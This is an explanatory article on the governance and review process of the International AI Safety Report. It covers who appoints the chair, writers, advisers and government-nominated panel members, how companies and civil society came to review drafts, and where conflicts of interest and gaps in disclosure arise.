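# How governments and experts review the International AI Safety Report

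## The report and the people who make it

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a survey of published research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can handle many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they bring and how companies and governments might manage those risks. It includes no original experiments and recommends no policies. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award for computing. The UK government commissioned the Report and provides most of its administrative staff. About thirty governments, along with the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries), nominate people to read and advise on the drafts.

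### What the governments at Bletchley Park asked for

The Report originated at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On 2 November, the countries present agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the state of the science. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. This short statement is the closest thing the Report has to a founding charter. Its notes list 29 countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU.

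These governments wanted a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, that would keep pace as the models improved. They had committed to building it together in the Bletchley Declaration a day earlier. In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A shared summary of the research cannot settle which of these errors a government should risk, but it might spare thirty governments from each having to argue about what the research has found.

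The Report's scope was deliberately narrow. It would summarise the best existing research, identify where more was needed, and appear before the next summit. It would inform policy without recommending any, and complement the work of the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum.

As host of the summit, the UK picked the Chair. In its summary of the summit, the UK government says that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Bengio and that all the countries attending welcomed the initiative. The UK also promised to set up a Secretariat. An Expert Advisory Panel (the Panel) of representatives from the other governments would advise on the Report.

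From the start, the Report had to be independent while also taking advice from people whom governments chose. The official accounts of how these fit together are hard to reconcile. In February 2024, Bengio said in the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* that the Bletchley countries "will all have a hand in its writing". A year later, officials wrote in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* that "there was no industry or government influence over the content". Both statements come from promotional material and neither is precise. Nominees could advise on a draft without controlling it, in which case the first statement overstates governments' role and the second understates it. Resolving this requires knowing who holds which job and under what rules.

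### The editions so far

The original plan was for a first report in two publications, one in the second quarter of 2024 and one in the fourth. The first arrived on schedule and the second slipped by about a month. Since then the series has settled into something like a yearly report, with supplements called Key Updates in between:

- May 2024: the interim edition. According to Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, it reached the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May, with contributions from over 70 experts.
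- 29 January 2025: the first full report, the work of 100 experts by the UK government's count. It went before the AI Action Summit in Paris the following month.
- 15 October 2025: the first Key Update, on capabilities and what they imply for risk. The date is that of the Australian Government's *First key update* (2025).
- 25 November 2025: the second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, which Canberra republished as the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025).
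- 3 February 2026: the second full report, the date of the press release in the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The AI Impact Summit in India followed later that month.

The report's name has changed. At Bletchley it was called the "State of the Science" report. In February 2024 the UK renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The interim edition used a slight variant of that title, and the present name dates from the first full report.

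The Report's scope has also changed, and the latest edition is closer than the one before it to what governments first asked for. The Bletchley mandate was about frontier AI, but the first two publications covered general-purpose AI broadly, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped those four topics and limited the Report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio attributes the change to extensive consultation and says the narrower scope also keeps the Report from duplicating the work of the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

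No further Key Update seems to have appeared in 2026, and an Australian Government page last revised on 1 June still counted the November supplement as the "second of 2". The UK government has moved the Report to its own website and says future reports will appear there. This suggests the series will continue, but no 2027 edition appears to have been announced.

The Chair's position is no better documented. In early 2025 the UK government said only that Bengio would stay on for that year. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Peter Kahl (2026), a commentator who has followed the contracts around the Report, puts the end of Bengio's last documented term at 31 March 2026 and identifies no renewal. The lack of a public notice is weak evidence that Bengio has left, and no successor has emerged. He now holds a similar post at the United Nations, whose *Panel Members* lists him as co-chair of the UN's scientific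 panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

The Secretariat's long-term home is also undecided. The UK agreed with the participating countries to keep running it until they choose a permanent home, and there is no public sign yet that they have.

### Who does what, and who appoints them

The UK government chose the Chair, and the Chair chooses the report's writers and the senior researchers who advise them. Other governments take part through the Panel. This division dates from rules made in February 2024, and it means that no government apart from the UK has a formal say in who drafts the text.

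The Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for the Report and oversees it from beginning to end. He takes advice from the Panel but makes the final decisions on scope, writers and wording. He also founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and LawZero, a non-profit. Both connections come up in arguments about the Report's independence.

The writing team drafts the text. The Chair appoints the team's members, while the Secretariat handles recruitment and may advise him on the mix of people. For the 2026 edition the team had 33 members: two lead writers (Stephen Clare, who works independently, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria), three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other contributors, most of them from universities, think tanks and research organisations. Two more researchers, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, advised the Chair while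 he planned the edition and were consultants to the team from July 2025.

The UK funds some of this work. Kahl writes that in April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract to Mila, with no competitive bidding. He says this was because Bengio needed research and writing staff under his own direction, and Mila could hire them. If Kahl reads the notice correctly, the UK pays for at least part of the drafting as well as the administration.

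The Chair appoints established researchers as Senior Advisers, who guide the writers and review drafts. Governments have no part in choosing them. The interim edition had 26 and the 2026 edition had 24, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Senior Advisers are easy to confuse with the Panel, since both groups consist largely of eminent people who comment on the same draft.

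Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the Panel, which advises the Chair on content. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) describes the Panel's contribution in its front matter as "technical feedback only", and the 2026 edition uses the same phrase. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the notice that lists the Panel's members, says they are also to share and promote the findings in their own countries after publication. That gives governments a reason to want a text their nominee can defend at home, which is probably part of why they take part in the review.

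The Secretariat runs the process. Nine of its 14 staff for the 2026 edition came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and five came from Mila. Most of the Secretariat's work is administrative, but some of it can affect the text. It convenes the Panel, collates its comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises the Chair on making the Report suitable for policymakers. A comment from another country's nominee therefore passes through an office staffed mostly by the UK government before it leads to an edit, though the Chair decides the final wording.

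The last group is the external reviewers, who are subject specialists, companies and civil society organisations that comment on drafts but don't belong to the Panel or the Senior Advisers. For the 2026 report, they included 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Subject specialists see early drafts, while the companies, civil society groups, Panel and Senior Advisers see a consolidated draft. According to the UK government, the Secretariat organised the external review of the first full report. The 2024 rules do not provide for external reviewers, so their role is based on practice.

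### The Principles and Procedures

The rules, usually called the Principles and Procedures, are a few pages long. The UK government published them on 1 February 2024, the same day it presented the Panel, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They define each body's role and how to settle disputes. The government said at the time that it had drawn on best practice in bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. It later wrote that the Chair and the Panel had agreed on the rules, so the nominees presumably had some say in the limits on their own role.

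The first part sets out aims and standards. The process should be open, subject to government confidentiality and security classification. Contributors should hold a broad range of views, and the Report should be transparent about their interests. The text should state expert agreement clearly and explain the reasons for any disagreement. Because the field moves fast, writers may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed. This gives reviewers more to check, since a source may reach the draft without anyone outside the process having checked it.

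Paragraph 11 adds that reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations". A reviewer therefore cannot get the Report to call for licences for large models, or to warn against them, but can still contest how it describes the evidence. A sentence on whether AI helps novices build biological weapons, for example, could influence a policy debate about as much as an explicit recommendation would, depending on how strongly the writers word it.

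The second part covers the Chair's authority, appointments, the Panel's meetings and the handling of disagreement. Paragraph 15 limits everything after it to "the first two iterations of the first report", which are the editions of May 2024 and January 2025. Under paragraph 14, the principles and procedures should be reviewed and updated before any further report. The aims and standards, including the ban on policy recommendations, come before paragraph 15 and have no such limit.

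Read literally, the rules expired with the first full report, so the February 2026 edition needed new or renewed ones. It is hard to establish whether it got them. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the web page that carries the rules, showed only one change by 14 October 2025, a new list of Panel members in July. The first Key Update came out the next day. The rules may have been revised between then and February, but no revised text seems to be public.

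The old rules seem to have carried on. On the same web page, the UK government presented them as current while looking ahead to the second publication. In the opening pages of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the contributors and the process without citing the rules, but they reuse the rules' language. They write that the Panel "advises the Chair on the content of the Report", and that the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" and has overseen the work "from beginning to end".

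Practice has also departed from the 2024 rules in places. They give the OECD no seat on the Panel, but it has had one since the 2025 edition. Similar wording about roles also doesn't show that the procedure for disputes, such as a disagreement with a government's nominee, still applied in 2026. The Principles and Procedures count as the governing rules for the first two publications. They are probably a good guide to what happened with the 2026 edition, but they don't count as its governing rules.

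## The stages of review and the reviewers governments do not nominate

Most of the people and organisations that comment on a draft of the Report are not on the Panel. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues thank 71 individual specialists, 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, and list 24 Senior Advisers. The Panel had nominees from 32 countries and international organisations, so nominees made up less than a fifth of the names. This count is only a rough guide, because several people may comment for one organisation, and a writer probably thinks longer about a note from a government's nominee than about one from a single academic.

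### Early drafts and the consolidated draft

The 2026 review had two rounds. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the other reviewers read the consolidated draft.

Lead writer Stephen Clare gives the best account of the specialists' part. A week after publication, he and Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, appeared on *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), a podcast episode from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. According to StationLM's machine transcript (2026), Clare said the writers themselves had picked "domain experts to review specific sections". These are presumably the 71 "informal reviewers" in the acknowledgements. Many of them work in fields that match particular sections. For example, David Autor and Anton Korinek are economists who study technology and work, and Sander van der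 Linden and Jon Roozenbeek are psychologists who study misinformation.

A specialist who reads an early draft can change a lot within one section. If a key study is missing, or the writer has misread an experiment, there is still time to rework the argument before the summary and other sections depend on it. But someone who has read only the pages on cyberattacks can't judge whether the Report as a whole gives cyberattacks too much weight.

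The writers chose their own reviewers, which is a weakness, since an editor would normally do that at an academic journal. Three of the 71 (Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South) had also been writers on the January 2025 edition, so they knew the project well but lacked an outsider's view. The review of the consolidated draft partly makes up for this, because the writers had no say in who sat on the Panel or among the Senior Advisers.

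Readers of the consolidated draft can comment on its balance, consistency and tone. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, complained that the general tone of the interim edition was too negative, which nobody could have judged from one section. Reading a full draft is a lot of work. In the published versions, the conclusion starts on page 83 of the interim edition, page 214 of the January 2025 edition and page 146 of the 2026 edition.

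By this stage the subject of the Report is largely fixed. Bengio doesn't say whom he consulted before he narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks, but he probably settled the scope during the planning phase, which ran from February to July 2025. A civil society group that wanted copyright or bias back in the Report could ask when the consolidated draft arrived, but the writers would have had to produce a new section in the last months. Unless Bengio had consulted such groups earlier, they were commenting on a Report whose scope others had set.

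There may also have been a third round. Under the 2024 rules, the Panel is the only group of reviewers with the right to see a near-final draft after giving its earlier comments. Bengio and colleagues don't mention this step in their description of the 2026 process. If it took place, governments' nominees could see how the writers had handled everyone's comments before publication, while companies, civil society groups and perhaps the Senior Advisers could not. It is also unclear how long each round lasted.

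### How the review grew between editions

Only the 2026 edition has a published description of the full sequence of review stages. For the other editions, the order has to be worked out from forewords, acknowledgements and the rules. The table below counts the names in each publication's opening pages.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | Key Updates, October and November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
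| Known order of review | Panel on scope, later Panel on the full draft | Panel on drafts, then on a near-final draft; place of other reviewers unknown | Unknown | Specialists on early drafts; then Panel, Senior Advisers, companies and civil society on a consolidated draft |
| Senior Advisers | 26 | 32 | 23 for each | 24 |
| Individuals thanked for comments or support | 3 | 6 | 5, then 3 | 71 |
| Civil society organisations | 4 | 19 | None listed | 30 |
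| Companies | None, by choice | 14 | None listed | 18 |

The Panel became involved at an earlier stage of the interim edition than the 2026 description suggests it did two years later. In his foreword to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanks the Panel's members for first shaping the scope and later commenting on the full draft. Governments' nominees therefore had a say in what the Report would cover before they had a draft to comment on. Specialists and what Bengio calls "a very limited set of civil society organisations" helped with particular sections.

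The five organisations the Secretariat thanks are all based in the UK: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute. The last of these is part of the UK government and hosted the Secretariat, so the UK could comment through it as well as through its nominee on the Panel. No other government appears in the acknowledgements in this way. The organisations were probably all British because Bengio and his team had only about six months from commission to publication, and these were the easiest to reach.

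The sequence for the January 2025 edition is harder to reconstruct. Under the rules, the Panel was to comment on drafts at two or more meetings before it received the near-final draft. The UK government (2025) says the Report followed these rules, which implies that the Panel received that draft. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and the Report was published 55 days later, on 29 January.

Writing officially ended on 5 December, so most of the reviewing must have happened before then, unless the writers kept revising the text afterwards. The Panel may have read the near-final draft in the eight weeks that followed, or that time may have been spent only on production. It is also unclear whether companies and civil society groups saw the text before the Panel, after it or at the same time. The Chair's note on o3, a new OpenAI model, was written during those eight weeks, so outside reviewers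 probably never saw the note in draft.

### The Key Updates

The two supplements of late 2025 seem to have had a narrower review. Both list the Panel and the same 23 Senior Advisers in their opening pages. But in the first, which the UK government published in October, the Secretariat and writers thank only five people for comments, and in the November supplement they thank only three. Neither includes a list of companies or civil society organisations. All eight people are among the 71 informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, so the writers may have used the supplements to try out material for the full Report, or may just have carried the names over.

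However, the Australian Government's pages on the first and second Key Updates name four Australian organisations as civil society and industry contributors: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. Its page on the 2026 edition names the same four, and that edition's acknowledgements confirm them. Officials may have copied the list from one page to the next. The Key Updates' acknowledgements are better evidence, though they could be incomplete.

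A shorter review would make sense for a document meant to catch up with a few months of research. It also gave companies less opportunity to influence the supplements. The November Key Update covered technical safeguards and risk management, the subject on which companies have the most to explain and defend.

### The Senior Advisers, as guides and as reviewers

Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the Senior Advisers provide "direction, advice, and support to the writing group". The 2026 edition describes them as one of the groups that review the consolidated draft, alongside the Panel and the companies. An adviser who gives direction can influence which questions a section addresses before it is written, so one who also reviews the draft is checking work that he or she helped to plan.

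The Senior Advisers seem closer to the writing team in 2024. In his closing note to the interim edition, Bengio says that he largely restricted input to the writers and the Senior Advisers, and that the two groups worked together on how comprehensively to cover the risks. The 2026 description puts the advisers outside the writing team. Their role may have changed, or the writers may have needed only a short list of who reads the draft and left out what the advisers do earlier.

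Casper's recollection suggests that advisers still have more influence than other readers. He said on the podcast that writers had no duty to accept changes from industry or government, but had to take up feedback from some of the Report's "formal" chairs, members and advisers. He was speaking loosely, and "advisers" could mean the Senior Advisers or Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who advised the Chair. Bengio and colleagues make no such distinction in print. They say they incorporate feedback from all reviewers "where appropriate". If Casper meant the Senior Advisers, the researchers Bengio picked have more influence on the text than the governments' nominees.

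The group of Senior Advisers changes slowly. Of the 24 for 2026, 23 had served on the January 2025 edition and 16 since the interim edition. The one newcomer was Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Returning advisers can notice when a claim has become stronger without new evidence, and they know which of their old objections the writers ignored. They may also be less likely than newcomers to question how the Report divides up its subject.

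It is unclear how closely the Senior Advisers read the drafts. Public accounts from them of which drafts they received, or how long they had, are hard to find. The publication schedule suggests a heavy workload, since the two Key Updates and the 2026 edition came out within 16 weeks of each other and all three list the same 23 people, who have full-time jobs elsewhere. Some probably read every chapter and others only the pages on their own field.

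A Senior Adviser's listing is also weak evidence that they agree with the text. According to the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the Report does not necessarily represent the views of anyone in the advisory groups. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan are both listed, and they have expressed very different public views on how dangerous AI is likely to be. Under the rules, Senior Advisers share credit as contributors, so an adviser who disliked the final text would still be named in it. The rules give Panel members, but not Senior Advisers, the right to have a differing view printed.

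### How companies came to review the Report

In his closing note, Bengio says the team excluded input from private sector representatives from the interim edition "to avoid conflicts of interest". He also argues for including companies, because they had driven most of the recent advances in AI capabilities and had produced research on measuring and reducing risks, which the Report already cited. He therefore calls for "submissions of evidence from companies and civil society" for the next edition, and gives an email address for submissions, with details to follow.

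While Bengio was turning companies away, company employees could still comment on the interim draft if a government had nominated them to the Panel. Japan's nominee was Hiroaki Kitano of the Sony Group, and the nominees of Mexico and the Philippines also listed private firms as their affiliations. Their role was to advise on behalf of their countries, and none of their firms was a leading developer of general-purpose AI.

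The invitation was to submit evidence, but by January 2025 the UK government was listing 14 companies as "reviewers". Reviewers read the draft and ask for changes to it, whereas those who submit evidence only send the writers a document to assess and, if it is public, cite. In his foreword, Bengio thanked the companies and civil society groups for feedback that had made the Report more comprehensive. Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the appeal for evidence led to a place in the review.

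Eleven companies reviewed both full editions.

| | Both editions | January 2025 only | February 2026 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Advai, Anthropic, Cohere, Deloitte, G42, Google DeepMind, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft | Lelapa AI, Shutterstock, Zhipu | Digital Umuganda, Domyn, HumAIn, LG AI Research, Naver, OpenAI, Qhala |
| Civil society | 18 organisations, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation, RAND and the Royal Society | Australia's Temporary AI Expert Group | 12 organisations, among them AI Safety Asia, the Equiano Institute, the Institute for Law & AI and NASSCOM |

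OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is missing from the January 2025 list but appears in the 2026 one. Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large models, appears in 2025 but not in 2026. There is no public explanation for either change. The acknowledgements would look the same whether a company declined, missed a deadline or never received an invitation.

Zhipu, the only large Chinese developer on either year's list of reviewers, did not review the 2026 edition, so no leading Chinese developer reviewed it. The draft still had readers in Beijing, because China had a nominee on the Panel and two of the Senior Advisers work at Tsinghua University. But a nominee or a professor can't correct a statement about how a Chinese company tests its models as well as the company could. Neither list includes DeepSeek, whose R1 model appears in the Chair's note to the January 2025 edition, or Elon Musk's company xAI.

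### How organisations get onto the list

There are no published criteria for choosing the outside organisations. The Secretariat, which organised their review for the first full report, could have drawn up the list itself, taken names from the writers, or asked Panel members to suggest organisations in their own countries.

Some evidence suggests that Panel members proposed these contributors. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names Australia's representative on the Panel and, in the next sentence, the Australian civil society and industry contributors. The department's page for the January 2025 edition does the same, and the contributors it lists include the Temporary AI Expert Group, which the Australian government had set up. Officials seem to regard these organisations as part of a national contribution, so the department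 could plausibly have proposed them.

The reviewers' home countries fit too. The reviewers include two research centres in Israel, one AI association each in New Zealand and Türkiye, and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, all from countries with a seat on the Panel. An open search for the most important reviewers in the world would probably not have turned up these organisations. The companies new in 2026 include Digital Umuganda from Rwanda, Qhala from Kenya, Domyn from Italy, and LG AI Research and Naver from South Korea, and those countries have seats as well. But the Secretariat could have produced the same pattern by simply seeking reviewers from as many participating countries as possible.

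Governments can't have nominated every outside reviewer. The 2026 edition's list of countries on the Panel does not include the United States, yet Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft, so someone other than an American nominee must have invited them. Most likely, the Secretariat or the writers approached the large developers, and some Panel members suggested organisations from their own countries. If so, some governments influenced the outside review as well as the Panel, though there is no evidence that any of them told an organisation what to write.

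### Whose interests a reader can see

In 2024 Bengio worried about a conflict of interest, because companies that sell general-purpose AI gain if an authoritative report describes their products as useful and their precautions as sound. Companies that reviewed the 2026 edition were also reading about their own conduct. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The November Key Update identifies three of these developers as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which reviewed the 2026 draft.

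The reply is that these companies know things that nobody else does. The evidence about those models came from the developers' own pre-release tests. Much of the Report's evidence on AI in real cyberattacks likewise comes from companies' security teams. In August 2024, between the interim edition and the first full report, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that rigour in scientific assessments of AI calls for an emphasis on peer-reviewed research, but that this "rules out the most current proprietary information held by industry leaders". Carnegie is not neutral here, since it reviewed both full editions as a civil society organisation.

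This reply is a good argument for taking evidence from companies, but a weaker one for giving them the draft. The writers are already allowed to cite work that has not been peer reviewed, so they can use a company's published test results without asking the company to comment on the Report. If the results are secret, readers can't check a reviewer's private assurance about them. Review does help with mistakes, because a developer can tell the writers that they have described its model wrongly or that a figure is out of date, but it could do most of that by seeing only the relevant paragraphs.

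Companies do not always get the changes they ask for. Casper said that one "very prominent AI organization" disliked a paragraph, in what he recalled as the first section, and failed to get it changed. As a writer, he had good reason to remember this refusal, and a single case doesn't show how many requests succeeded. Outsiders can't count them because the companies' comments are not public.

Other reviewers have a stake as well. An organisation that raises money to reduce the dangers of AI has some interest in a report that takes those dangers seriously, and so does a firm that sells safety testing. The Report's categories can also mislead. It lists NASSCOM, the trade association of the Indian technology industry, under civil society.

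Some of the civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition were reviewing the work of their own staff. The Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI each had an employee on the writing team. SaferAI's employee was a chapter lead, and Carnegie also had a Senior Adviser. Based on the affiliations given, none of the 18 companies had anyone on the writing team or among the Senior Advisers.

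Principle 7 of the 2024 rules, which has no end date, calls for reports to be transparent about "the sources used and the interests of those contributing to outputs". The writers have been more transparent about sources than about interests. In the interim edition, an asterisk marks every reference published by an AI company and every preprint with at least half its authors working at an AI company. The asterisks let readers see how much of a paragraph relies on company research.

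The contributor lists mostly give each person's name and employer. They don't include shareholdings, consultancies or research funding, so readers can't tell whether a university professor also advises a company or owns part of one. It is unclear whether contributors had to declare these interests privately. The team does seem to take employment seriously, since the January 2025 list notes that Pascale Fung served as a Senior Adviser before she took a job at Meta, and that Olubayo Adekanmbi served before he joined EqualyzAI.

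It is also unclear whether principle 7 covers reviewers. The rules use "contributors" for the writers and Senior Advisers, which suggests that it might not. But a company that gets a sentence changed has contributed to the output in any ordinary sense, and Bengio acknowledged this when he thanked the outside organisations in 2025.

The Report discloses least about the individual specialists, listing its 71 informal reviewers by name alone. They include James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. A reader who doesn't recognise those names can't tell from the page that they work for a company whose models the Report discusses. Bengio and colleagues give an affiliation for nearly every writer and Senior Adviser, and they could do the same for these reviewers.

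## The Expert Advisory Panel and the governments that nominate it

Readers know who nominated each Panel member, but it's harder to tell whether a member reviews the draft as a scientist with their own opinions or as an official who answers to a ministry. Slightly more than half the members on the January 2025 list were officials.

### How a country gets a seat

Under the UK government's 2024 rules, each country at the Bletchley summit names one person to the Panel, and so does the UN. The Secretariat forms the Panel by "working closely with the appropriate nations", but the nations decide whom to send. The rules set no qualifications, so a nominee need not have done AI research or work outside government. The rules also give Bengio no power to turn down a nominee.

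Bengio, whom the Panel advises, also chairs its meetings, and there should be at least two for each report. The rules include nothing on votes, a quorum or a spokesperson for the members. Thirty-odd people can't work through more than 200 pages in two meetings, so most of the detailed comments probably arrive in writing. When it announced the Panel, the UK government said members would be "engaging regularly", which may mean they meet more often than the minimum. No meeting dates or minutes seem to be public.

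Members have no fixed terms. Under the rules, membership is to be reviewed after each summit, and three summits, in Seoul, Paris and India, have taken place since the rules were published. It is unclear whether a review means asking governments to confirm their nominees or reconsidering which countries should have a seat.

Governments replace their nominees when they choose, and the public list can lag behind. By January 2025, the OECD had joined and the UK had replaced Angela McLean, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, with Chris Johnson, the chief scientific adviser at the science and technology department. The UK government didn't update the list on its website until July 2025.

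That July list, which the UK government published five months after the Paris summit, names the same person as the January 2025 edition for 27 of the 33 seats. Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and the OECD had new nominees. The entries for Australia and the Philippines read "Awaiting nomination". If the list was up to date, these two countries had no one on the Panel at the end of the planning phase, when Bengio was probably settling the scope of the 2026 edition. Both had representatives again by the time that edition came out.

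Official counts of the participating countries differ, partly because the membership changed and partly because of loose wording. The first Panel had 32 members, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The rules describe the same group as 31 representatives of nations plus a UN nominee, which counts the EU as a nation. The OECD joined later, bringing the total to 33.

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report lists panel members nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, for a total of 32 seats. The United States is not on the list. The Office of the Chair announced nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct for the combined total but easy to misread as more than 30 countries. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, writes more clearly on his website that 29 nations and the three organisations each nominated a representative.

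### Whom the governments chose

The January 2025 edition, published by the UK government, lists every Panel member's name and affiliation. The 2026 edition lists only the countries and organisations, and refers readers to the Report's website for the members' names.

One way to sort the panel members is by the employer or post listed next to each name. Anyone who works for a ministry, a minister, a public agency that carries out government policy, or an international organisation counts as a serving official. Staff of universities and research institutes count as academics, even if the state pays them, and people at private firms count as company staff. The other four members come from bodies that advise a government or bring officials together with researchers and industry, and are in a separate row.

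| Group, January 2025 | Members | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Officials of a country | 15 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| Officials of an international organisation | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |
| Academics | 8 | Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, South Korea, Spain |
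| Company staff | 3 | Japan, Mexico, Philippines |
| Advisory and partnership bodies | 4 | Indonesia, Netherlands, Rwanda, Ukraine |

By this rule, 18 of the 33 members were serving officials, or about 55%. Among the countries alone it was exactly half.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Ciarán Seoighe of Research Ireland and Ziv Katzir of the Israel Innovation Authority work for agencies that fund research and development, not for ministries. Andrea Monti is a legal expert for an undersecretary in the Italian government and may not be a civil servant. Without these three, the number of officials falls to 15. Someone could also argue that the four members in the last row are effectively part of the state, and counting them along with these three would give 22. Officials therefore made up between 45% and 67% of the Panel, depending on who is counted.

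The panel included people from government, research and industry. Saif Khan, the American nominee, worked for the US Department of Commerce, which administers export controls on advanced chips. Parts of the draft therefore dealt with matters on which his employer had policies to defend. Nuria Oliver, whom Spain nominated, directs ELLIS Alicante, a research institute that studies AI. Hiroaki Kitano, from Japan, was chief technology officer of Sony, a company with a commercial interest in how governments treat AI. All three had the same standing under the rules, and none had to leave their job to take part.

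Large, rich countries were somewhat more likely to send officials. Five of the G7 countries did, but Germany chose the head of a research centre and Japan chose Kitano. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He counts as an academic here, although the academy is a state institution. A member's employer doesn't show how free they are to disagree with the government that nominated them, which probably depends more on the country than on the job title.

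The label "official" also covers people with very different expertise. Mona Nemer is Canada's Chief Science Advisor, and Chris Johnson has a similar job in a British department. Governments usually give these posts to established scientists. The July 2025 list gives fuller job titles, some of them further from research. Türkiye's nominee, Ahmet Halit Hatip, ran EU and foreign relations at the industry ministry. Abby Warren, who had replaced Khan, was a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, responsible for AI and technology. A lawyer or a head of foreign relations might quickly spot a sentence that would cause trouble for a pending law, but is probably less able than Oliver to judge whether an experiment supports the claim the writers base on it.

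The nominees also vary in seniority. The UN's nominee, Amandeep Gill, is an Under-Secretary-General, while the United Arab Emirates' nominee in July 2025 was an associate project manager. A junior member may have more time to read the draft closely but less authority to commit a ministry to a position on it.

All four people who joined between the two lists were officials replacing other officials. The two empty seats had belonged to an academic, Bronwyn Fox, and a company staff member, Dominic Ligot. So in July 2025 officials held 18 of the 31 filled seats, or 58%. This count treats South Korea's Lee Kyoung Mu as an academic because the January list gave his affiliation as Seoul National University. The July list gives him the Nigerian nominee's exact job title, which is almost certainly a copying error.

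### Representatives or independent experts

The official documents describe Panel members both as representatives and as independent experts. In the 2024 rules, members are "nominated representatives" of their nations. Bengio and colleagues also call them representatives in the 2026 edition's description of the Panel, but their executive summary refers to "over 100 independent experts, including nominees" from countries and international organisations. This wording counts every nominee as an independent expert, although about half the countries had nominated their own officials a year earlier.

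Other bodies have written rules on whether members represent their governments. The European Commission appoints the members of its scientific panel on AI "in personal capacity", and has them sign declarations of confidentiality and commitment before they start. Members of the UN's scientific panel serve independently of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The Report's rules have no such clause, but they also don't tell members to follow their governments' instructions. A government can therefore treat its nominee as a delegate, or take no interest and leave the nominee to give their own views.

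Seoighe, Ireland's member, has given the fullest account by any member of how this works. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), an interview published the day after the first full report came out, he said he had worked as a conduit between the Report and Ireland's AI experts, including Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin and Alan Smeaton of Dublin City University. He used "we" when describing what the Irish side had wanted in the draft, including a mention of human rights.

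Seoighe took a third approach, gathering the opinions of researchers in Ireland and passing them on. He doesn't describe himself as giving his own expert view or relaying a minister's, so if he represented anyone, it was mainly Ireland's scientists. Consulting researchers is sensible for a country with one seat, since no single person knows enough about cyberattacks, biology and the labour market to review the whole draft well.

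It also means that more people contributed to the review than the contributor list shows. Leavy is on the January 2025 list as a Senior Adviser, although Seoighe recalled her as part of the core writing group. O'Sullivan and Smeaton aren't on it. If other members consulted colleagues in the same way, dozens of people may have influenced the Panel's comments without being named in the Report. Some could have been officials, even where the nominee was an academic. The rules don't cover whether members may share drafts with people in their home countries.

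Comparable accounts from other members are scarce, and most of the remaining evidence comes from their employers and governments. In February 2024 Oliver's institute, ELLIS Alicante, announced her appointment in *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The announcement describes the Report as a collaboration among scientists and repeats the expectation that members will promote the findings in their own countries. This expectation gives even an academic like Oliver a public role on behalf of the Report, but it isn't in the Principles and Procedures.

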